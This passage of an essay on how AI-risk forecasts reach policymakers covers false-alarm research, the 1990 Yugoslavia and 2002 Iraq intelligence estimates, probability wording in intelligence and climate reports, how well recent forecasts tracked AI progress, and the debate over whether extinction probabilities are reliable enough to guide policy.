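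The least controlled of these studies found the largest change in estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event in March about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The study had no comparison group, and its audience had chosen to come and was already very worried. If the pattern is real, an alarming case is most persuasive to people new to AI, including many legislators.

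*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023) reports the only one of these experiments that involved legislators. Researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, for example about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, while others offered expert information or only described the think tank. The Living Library reports that offices that received a story were 30% more likely to engage than those that received only the description, and that expert information worked just as well. The experiment counted clicking a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar, as engagement, and did not measure votes.

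These studies suggest that the choice of subject and story affects how people respond. None of them gave people both an honest and an inflated estimate of the same risk, so they don't show whether a forecast of 30% would persuade better than one of 10%.

### The cost of false alarms

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates. After allowing for other differences, such as the strength of the storm, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the recent false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is probably because people had stopped taking shelter, but casualty records don't show how people responded to the warnings.

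In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants used advice from a computer aid to decide each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if they didn't and the roads froze. People whose aid raised more false alarms followed its advice less and made worse decisions, but reducing false alarms slightly did not help significantly. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. A forecaster worried about crying wolf may therefore gain more from giving a probability than from staying silent until she is surer.

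Other researchers have found little or no cry-wolf effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. The false-alarm rate in a person's county predicted neither whether they said they would take protective action nor what they believed the rate to be. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would take shelter. People may act differently during a real warning than they say they would in a survey, so the casualty figures still count as evidence. But the survey suggests that people forgive many false alarms, at least when heeding a warning takes only half an hour in the basement.

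### The cost of missed warnings

A forecaster who avoids false alarms by issuing fewer warnings will miss more disasters, which people also resent. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger et al., 2015) found that people in tornado-prone areas trusted the US National Weather Service less if they thought it often missed tornadoes or often raised false alarms. The service had left the uncertainty out of its Red River forecasts to keep the public's confidence, but after the flood the mayor of East Grand Forks publicly blamed it for getting the crest so wrong.

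One missed event can damage a forecaster's credibility more than several false alarms, even when the listener is perfectly rational. Suppose an official is 90% sure that a forecaster is reliable. Events she gives a 1% chance happen 1% of the time if she is reliable and 10% of the time if she isn't. When one of them happens, the official's confidence in her should fall from 90% to 47%. Suppose instead that she gives a danger a 30% chance and nothing happens. The chance of that was 70% if she is reliable and, say, 97% if she is an alarmist. His confidence should fall only to 87%, and it would take about seven such false alarms to lower it as much as the single miss did.

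A forecaster loses this protection if she says flatly that the disaster will or won't happen, because one year's outcome can then prove her wrong. Putting a year in a scenario's title, as AI 2027 does, also makes it easy for critics to call the scenario a false alarm when that year passes uneventfully, even if its authors thought later dates were quite likely.

False reassurance can lead to deaths as well as a loss of trust. In March 2009, after months of small earthquakes around the Italian city of L'Aquila, a civil protection official told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. A week later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Some survivors said that relatives had stayed indoors because of the reassurance. In 2012 a court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court later cleared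 the scientists, but not the official.

Forecasters who remember such cases have a personal reason to overstate dangers, much like the one Silver suspected behind the Weather Channel's rain forecasts.

### Would ministers and their staff react in the same way?

Ministers may use the same mental shortcut as the students who guessed strangers' weights. In Vivalt and Coville's experiments, policymakers misjudged evidence about as much as researchers did, which suggests that experience in government doesn't prevent such errors. The main difference is that a minister hears from companies and rival experts who have every reason to point out an adviser's mistakes, and has staff who can check the adviser's record. The staff may then behave like the people who paid for feedback, who were unaffected by confidence, while a minister who meets the forecaster for ten minutes may behave like those who didn't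 pay.

The closest test of how officials handle probabilities is Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser's *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), which gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions with the risks described in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information. That counts against the fear that numbers make officials reckless. But numbers may also delay urgent action on AI, because officials who want more information may wait for it.

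The tornado studies are a weaker guide to how policymakers would respond to AI forecasts. Residents of Oklahoma hear many warnings and soon learn whether each was right, while a minister may hear one serious warning about AI and leave office before anyone knows whether it was correct. Officials might also forgive fewer false alarms than residents do, because restricting an industry could cost billions, while sheltering from a tornado takes a family very little effort.

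Governments have had expensive false alarms too. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the head of the US Centers for Disease Control wrote of a "strong possibility" of an epidemic, without giving a number. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and more than 40 million people got the vaccine. Some of them developed a rare form of paralysis, the epidemic never came, and the agency's head lost his job. Yet when a new swine flu appeared in 2009, the government again bought vaccine for the whole country. By then, most of the officials who had lived through the first campaign had left.

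## What do intelligence and climate assessments show?

Intelligence agencies and climate scientists were writing forecasts for governments long before anyone forecast AI risks for them, and critics have accused each group of both exaggerating and understating dangers. Two American intelligence estimates show that uptake can have little to do with accuracy. In October 1990 the agencies correctly forecast the break-up of Yugoslavia, but policy barely changed. In October 2002 they wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, which became a main argument for war.

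Both documents were National Intelligence Estimates, which give the combined judgement of the US intelligence agencies. Analysts normally take several months to produce one. Agency representatives review the draft line by line, and an agency that disagrees can add a dissent.

### Yugoslavia, 1990

The Director of Central Intelligence's *Yugoslavia Transformed* (1990) predicted that Yugoslavia would "cease to function as a federal state within one year" and probably dissolve within two. It also predicted bitter ethnic violence and an Albanian uprising in Kosovo, and said the United States and its allies could do little to hold the country together. It gave no percentages, and no agency dissented. The analyst who wrote the first draft had expected the country to survive its problems. Marten van Heuven, the intelligence officer in charge, had recently visited Belgrade and found this unconvincing,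 so he gave the job to someone else.

Slovenia and Croatia declared independence the following June, and by the spring of 1992 the old federation was gone. In *Unheeded Warning of War*, a study for the CIA, Treverton and Miles (2015) call the estimate "stunningly prescient". It was less accurate about the fighting. The analysts expected a revolt in Kosovo to tie down Serbian forces, so they judged a full-scale war between the republics unlikely within the two years. The revolt didn't come, and war broke out in Croatia in 1991 and in Bosnia in 1992.

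Officials noticed the estimate, which leaked to the *New York Times* within six weeks. According to van Heuven, working-level staff in the State Department's European bureau took it seriously, but more senior people thought it was overblown. The American ambassador in Belgrade worried that it would discourage efforts to prevent the worst. Top officials were busy preparing for war over Kuwait and trying to keep the Soviet Union together. James Dobbins, then a senior State Department official, recalled that they would have looked at a crisis a year away and said, "that's a problem we'll have to deal with later."

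David Gompert, who handled Europe at the White House, told Treverton and Miles that the estimate mostly confirmed what he already knew. He had needed a course of action whose consequences "would not be horrible", and the analysts hadn't offered one. The historian Josip Glaurdić concludes that the White House had extensive information about events in Yugoslavia. Some of this may be hindsight, since Treverton and Miles held their interviews more than 20 years later, and officials who failed to prevent a war have reason to say that nobody had shown them how. But a more alarming forecast would hardly have helped, because the analysts had already said flatly that the federation would collapse.

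Nobody seems to have pressed the analysts to reach a different conclusion. Van Heuven had commissioned the estimate himself, and the analysts were later criticized for keeping too far from policymakers. Treverton and Miles think the analysts might have had more effect if they had asked what officials were considering and then set out ways to manage a break-up. Van Heuven replied that judging policy wasn't the analysts' job, and that they would probably have lost their unanimity if they had added options.

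### Iraq, 2002

The Iraq estimate was rushed. On September 9, 2002, a senator asked for it within three weeks, and the Senate voted to authorise war on October 11. In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They judged with moderate confidence that it had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence in their ability to say when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda.

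The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, concluded, "These assessments were all wrong." Inspectors found no significant chemical or biological stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991. The agencies had been right about little except Iraq's missiles, which exceeded the range the United Nations allowed.

The WMD Commission traced the error partly to an earlier one in the opposite direction. In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. Analysts who remembered this began to require proof that Iraq had no weapons, and they took missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things.

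The analysts also based inferences on other inferences without carrying the doubts from one step to the next. From satellite pictures of activity at ammunition depots, they inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and from that they inferred that it had recently made more. They didn't realise that the agencies had begun photographing Iraq more than twice as often, which may explain much of the apparent increase in activity. If an argument has three steps, each with an 80% chance of being right when the previous ones are, there is only a 51% chance that all three are right.

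The document did include some doubts. The State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence for a revived nuclear programme inadequate. Most agencies believed the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium, but the bureau thought they were probably for artillery rockets. Experts at the Department of Energy agreed with the bureau about the tubes but still believed, for other reasons, that the nuclear programme was restarting. The CIA said it would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The phrase "most agencies" therefore hid a disagreement about the main evidence, in which the specialists were in the minority.

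The shorter versions expressed fewer doubts. Drafters dropped phrases such as "we assess" while reconciling the summary with a paper for the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee criticized the public paper most sharply for systematically altering the classified text. Among its examples, the committee cited a passage in which the agencies had admitted to having "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile.

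Few legislators read the full version. In 2007 The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* described a survey of senators who had voted on the war. Twenty-two said they had read all 92 pages beforehand, while the offices of 38 said they hadn't or couldn't recall. A former congressional intelligence aide told the newspaper the true number was certainly below ten. The readers also disagreed about what the document showed. Patrick Leahy said the findings were enough to make him vote against the war, while Pat Roberts concluded that Iraq had the weapons.

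The White House had made up its mind before the estimate existed. Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that Vice President Dick Cheney had already said that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) quotes Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' assessments of Iraq, as saying that the administration first requested one a year after the invasion. The administration's use of the estimate was therefore symbolic, but the estimate may have influenced Congress. Senator Jay Rockefeller said in 2004 that Congress would not have authorised the war if it had known what it knew by then (PBS, 2004). He was speaking in hindsight, but his statement suggests that an inaccurate estimate can matter even when the people leading the campaign for war don't need it.

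### Did policymakers pressure the analysts?

Two official inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analyst's judgement about Iraq's weapons. The Senate committee reached that finding in 2004, but the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reports that its Democratic members objected, saying senior officials had created a climate of pressure by stating their own conclusions publicly and forcefully beforehand. The WMD Commission reached the same finding a year later, after questioning the analysts in detail. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), however, argued that the sudden shift between earlier assessments and the October estimate suggested undue influence but didn't prove it.

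The inquiries relied heavily on what analysts said about themselves, and people may not notice when powerful readers' expectations affect them. The Commission did find a climate in which some analysts thought doubts would be unwelcome. One Energy Department analyst said that nobody had pressed the department, but that it "did not want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding. After the invasion, two CIA analysts who pushed for the agency to correct its assessments had to leave their unit. The State Department's analysts worked in the same climate but still dissented.

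Neither inquiry settled how policymakers had used the estimate. The Commission had no authority to investigate that, and the Senate committee postponed the question until a later report. According to Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee then found that some of the administration's inaccurate claims had not come from the agencies' judgements. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Pillar complained that officials chose raw reports that suited them and used those reports in public without the analysts' interpretation.

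A former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau told the Commission that intelligence chiefs have to be close to the president for their work to be relevant, but that closeness can compromise their objectivity. The Yugoslavia and Iraq cases were picked for their contrast, so they can't prove that distance makes forecasts accurate and closeness makes them useful. Historians write about these estimates because they turned out so strikingly, and an accurate forecast that officials quietly acted on would attract much less attention. A proper test would take a large sample of estimates, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and count how many were accurate, how many were used by officials, and how many were both.

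### Putting numbers on "probably"

Analysts wrote most of the estimates in words rather than numbers, so anyone running that test would struggle to decide which had been accurate. The Iraq estimate came close to a number when it put the chances that Iraq's weapons programme included smallpox at "even". But a 50% chance can mean that strong evidence points both ways or that nobody knows. The Senate committee listed the smallpox sentence among those that overstated what the agencies knew.

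Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, had tried to address this problem decades earlier. As he told it in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, his interest began with another forecast about Yugoslavia. In 1951 he and his colleagues wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on the country that year was "a serious possibility". When a senior State Department official asked what odds they meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

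Kent proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases that express probability. American intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change later adopted their own scales. The table compares the main steps.

| Kent, 1964 | US intelligence agencies, 2015 | Climate panel, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
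| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

Many of Kent's colleagues resisted his scale. He called them poets, and himself and his allies mathematicians. The poets thought that numbers made judgements about foreign leaders' intentions look more precise than they were. One of them complained that Kent was turning the agency into a bookmaker's shop, and Kent replied that he would rather be a bookie than a poet. The agencies didn't make his scale mandatory, and they took half a century to put percentages into a common standard.

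In 2018, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and his colleagues tested the objection that numerical probabilities add meaningless detail. They rounded nearly 900,000 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to the broader categories expressed by terms such as "likely". Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, which it would not have done if the extra detail were meaningless. The loss of accuracy was largest for the best forecasters, and it also appeared in forecasts about events months away.

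This doesn't show that every analyst should give precise percentages. Tournament questions have clear answers within a year or so, and the participants got regular feedback. Friedman's earlier experiments with national security professionals found that numbers made them more cautious about risky action. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers instead of words made them more overconfident, especially if they were bad at estimating. Numbers seem to help people who receive forecasts, but forecasters need training to use them well.

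For rare disasters, even a good verbal scale may be too coarse. "Almost no chance" covers 1% to 5%, so an official whose decision threshold is 3% can't tell from the phrase whether to act.

### How readers misread the climate panel

Stephen Schneider, who described the double bind, also helped write the climate panel's first guidance on uncertainty, for its 2001 report. Under the panel's current system, authors rate their confidence in each finding from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Where they can, they also give a likelihood from the scale. In 2001 the panel called it "likely" that human activity had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" (at least 90%) in 2007 and "extremely likely" (at least 95%) in 2013.

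Many readers didn't take these words as the scientists intended. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from the 2007 report and asked what probability each conveyed. Their answers were too close to 50%. They took "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90%, and "very unlikely" to mean one above 10%. Showing them the panel's definitions helped little, but putting the numbers in the sentences helped more. Budescu's team later repeated the study in 24 countries and 17 languages, with similar results everywhere. The panel's summaries still define the terms in a footnote.

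The misreading makes nearly certain dangers seem less likely and improbable ones seem more likely. A panel that called an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" might therefore alarm readers more than it meant to.

### What governments do to the summary

Governments also have a say in what the climate panel tells them. Each report has a short Summary for Policymakers, and delegates from the member governments, now 195, must approve every line. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, which governments accept without editing line by line. This arrangement makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later. Several AI panels have borrowed parts of the climate panel's model.

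At a 1995 meeting of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in Madrid, delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pressed for weaker wording on whether humans were changing the climate. After a long argument over which adjective to use, the meeting settled on a "discernible" human influence. In 2014 the Harvard economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the IPCC report's chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had removed almost three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. Any government could object to a sentence that might hurt it in negotiations, and the easiest way to reach agreement was to delete the sentence.

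These anecdotes concern contentious passages. When Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of the panel's summaries in 2016, they found that government review generally lengthened them, most of all in the final session. Delegates often ask for explanations as well as deletions. The approval process probably removes politically awkward subjects more than it changes the numbers, which come from the full report.

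### Do scientists understate danger?

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama", contrary to sceptics' frequent accusations of alarmism. They cited comparisons of earlier projections with what happened. For example, satellites had measured sea level rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year since 1993, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate in 2001 had been less than 2. They suggested that scientists value restraint and moderation, and so hold dramatic results to a higher standard of proof than reassuring ones.

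One of their case studies was the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the panel projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the ocean, because the panel didn't think it understood that well enough to give a figure, as it said in the summary. A reader who remembered only "59 centimetres" would still have underestimated the danger, much as people in Grand Forks did when they heard only the central forecast for the river.

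In another case, NASA scientists warned in February 1992 that an ozone hole might soon open over the Arctic. The weather turned milder, no hole appeared that winter, and critics accused them of scaremongering. Anyone who has been through that has a reason to be more cautious about issuing the next warning, whatever the evidence.

The main objection is that the record is mixed. Brysse's team acknowledged that scientists had sometimes predicted too much change, though they thought this was less common. In 1990 the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked. The actual figure has been closer to 0.2°C, partly because some emissions grew more slowly than it assumed. The IPCC also had to withdraw a badly sourced claim in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature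 published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 10 matched what happened, or 14 after allowing for differences between the expected and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. If scientists generally understated change, the temperature forecasts should have been too low as well.

Even where the projections were too low, a wish to be believed is only one possible cause. The scientists behind the 2007 report may have left out the ice because they couldn't estimate its effect or couldn't agree on it. Showing that scientists slanted their projections would require comparing what they published with what they believed. A 2014 survey by Benjamin Horton and colleagues comes fairly close. They asked 90 sea-level experts how far the sea would probably rise by 2100 if emissions stayed high, and the typical answer was 70 to 120 centimetres. The panel's range, published the year before,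 was 52 to 98 centimetres. The difference may have other explanations, since the experts who replied may have been more worried than those who didn't, and the panel had relied mainly on physical models. Still, it is what one would expect if scientists understate in official reports the danger they privately expect.

The evidence for deliberate understatement is therefore suggestive at best, but the incentive is real, and it resembles the model in which an honest adviser plays down a danger to avoid looking like an alarmist. Forecasters who want to be believed may overstate or understate a risk, depending on which mistake last embarrassed their profession. Intelligence analysts who had underestimated the threat from Iraq in 1990 overestimated it in 2002, while atmospheric scientists who had warned of an ozone hole that never came had reason to make weaker claims afterward. An official who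 discounts every expert's warnings will make the error worse whenever the experts have already lowered their estimates.

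## How accurate have AI forecasts been, and can risk forecasts be scored?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Over the past two years, AI systems have passed many tests sooner than superforecasters, researchers and the public thought likely. Nobody can check whether the same people are also underestimating the danger, because no forecast of an AI catastrophe has come due.

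### Forecasts of what AI can do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions with known outcomes.

Three of these concerned language models' results on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had put the chances of AI achieving the scores it did at 9%, 7% and 20%, while experts had put them at 21%, 25% and 44%. A fourth question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

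If these four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But anyone who misjudged language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong, so the results were closer to one big surprise than to four.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Both groups underestimated some technologies but overestimated carbon removal. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

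The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public about AI roughly every month since the summer of 2025. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel that August, compared forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it.

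The table combines some of his examples with results from three other surveys. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Subject of the forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Participants in an online survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
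| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Panel's experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most of the panel | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Panel's superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
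| First solution of a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist missed by even more. The software forecast became outdated especially quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. Before the survey closed three weeks later, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

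The last row comes from a survey that AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes as the largest of its kind at the time. Todd reports that the survey's median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems. OpenAI's system solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models solved another, the Riemann hypothesis, on November 20.

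A median of 2054 means that the typical respondent thought the chance of a solution before then was about even, not that the researchers ruled out 2026. But other forecasts were also far too cautious. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it this soon, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

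Todd blames his errors partly on misreading test scores. When scores are very low, steady progress can keep doubling them, so a rise from 2% to 4% can be followed by one from 10% to 20%. He had expected something more like 10% to 12%. He was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Not every forecast underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the online survey in the table's first row. The survey's participants were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and fairly close on most other tests, but 20 percentage points too low on one cybersecurity test. They were forecasting only a short time ahead, and OpenAI's o3 model had recently raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, which may have helped them see how fast scores could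 rise.

### Who expected too much, and what happened to the economy

The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. He suggests that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true within six to 18 months would have done quite well. This scoring is generous, since a six-month forecast that takes 18 months is wrong by a factor of three. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website by AI Forecast Ledger, lists some larger misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its count of four misses out of five doesn't show how accurate forecasters are in general.

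AI 2027 also predicted faster progress than has occurred, but Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts because events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects were more accurate for the economy as a whole than for AI companies. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. They deserve only modest credit, because large economies rarely change quickly. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, participants in the online survey forecast only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned in 2025. Todd may have overestimated 2026 revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies.

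A forecaster could therefore expect AI capabilities to arrive much later than they do and still be roughly right about their effects on the world, at least for the first few years, but the risk of catastrophe depends on both the capabilities and the effects.

### Why this record doesn't settle the risk

The tournament's forecasters disagreed far more about catastrophe than about benchmarks. The median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

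The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. The experts did better on AI progress, but this is a weak test of whether that skill carries over to forecasting AI's dangers, because most of the 38 questions weren't about AI. It does rule out the simplest shortcut, which is to find the best forecasters and adopt their estimate of the risk.

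Faster progress should still raise some people's estimates. Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of superhuman AI by 2100, and a 1% chance that it would cause extinction if it arrived. Her estimate of the overall risk is 0.4%. If the results of 2026 convince her that superhuman AI is certain to arrive by then, her estimate rises to only 1%. To reach the experts' median of 3%, she would have to change her mind about what such a system would do, which mathematics benchmarks don't test.

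Extinction forecasts pose a further problem because only survivors can score them. Anyone alive in 2100 to score forecasts of extinction by that date will find that the lowest probabilities scored best, whatever the true risk was.

Estimates also still differ widely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends its surveys' 5% median for extinction-like outcomes, which changed little across several wordings of the question. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. At least one of these figures must be badly wrong, and forecasters have no agreed way to find out which.

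### The case against extinction probabilities

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) concluded from disagreements like these that governments should ignore the probability estimates. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI extinction risk.

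A forecaster can try to justify an estimate of extinction risk from AI in three ways. She can point to similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents. But nothing like extinction by AI has happened before, and comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution don't show whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system. She can calculate the risk from a well-tested theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and physics connects an asteroid's size to how often one like it hits the Earth. No such theory exists for technology and politics. Or she can offer her own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a forecasting tournament, the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100.

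Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record can't make up for a lack of reasons, because you can't tell from a forecaster's record whether she exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability, and another who does the same except that she never goes below 1%. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each would have to answer about a trillion questions before we could be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, a common alternative, each would have to answer about a hundred million.

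That example makes the problem look harder than it is. The numbers are so large because the 1% floor affects only one question in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. Someone who suspected the second forecaster could test her on rare events alone. If she gave each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, about three should happen. If her figures were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened, so that result would put them in serious doubt. Questions about dam failures or bank collapses could provide such a test, but they would only show whether she exaggerates rare dangers in general. The main obstacle to testing whether she exaggerates this one is the lack of similar cases.

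Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, naming a high probability has become a way to show commitment.

The last part of their argument is political. They say a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could be expected to accept, and that a stranger's hunch doesn't qualify. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They do support forecasts of milestones, such as test results and economic effects, if the outcome is clear enough to judge.

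That proviso is hard to meet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, notes that the 2023 survey gave 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The Forecasting Research Institute defines artificial general intelligence in detail for its panel, but will count it as having arrived when most panellists agree that it has. The institute also had to correct an early result, according to its *Introducing LEAP*. It had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later describe the pace of progress, then reported their answers as though they were probabilities of that progress.

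### The replies

The most direct reply is that a government that refuses to use a risk estimate still acts on an implicit one. If it rejects a precaution that would remove the risk for a thousandth of the disaster's cost, it is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%. An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus made a similar point about Narayanan and Kapoor, who make a forecast themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but don't say by how much.

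Their best answer is that anyone who wants to restrict others must first make the case for it, and that until then the government should leave people alone. This burden of proof is a respectable principle, but it's a choice about values, and in practice it works just like a high decision threshold. An official who adopts it should know that it will sometimes mean doing nothing about a real danger.

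The Metaculus employee also argued that numerical forecasts are useful for events without close precedents. In mid-December 2021 the site's users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine within about a year. Their estimate was 45% by January 28 and jumped to 70% on February 11, while some commentators were still writing that no invasion would happen. The invasion began on February 24. But Europe has seen many invasions, so this example is stronger evidence that numerical forecasts are useful for war than for extinction.

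A stronger reply is that forecasters can name events that would make catastrophe more likely and be scored on those. For example, a sceptic might put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried forecaster at 10%. The sceptic gives a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down a national power grid within three years, and says publicly in advance that such an attack would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 5%. The worried forecaster gives the attack an 80% chance, and it would raise his estimate only to 10.2% because he already expects it. If the attack happens, her Brier score on that question is 0.98 and his is 0.04 (lower is better).

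Even if the attack happens, it won't show whether 5% or 10.2% was the right figure. Indicators can test a forecaster's account of how events will unfold up to the final warning sign, but forecasting the step from that sign to the catastrophe still requires judgement.

### Which arguments hold up after 2026?

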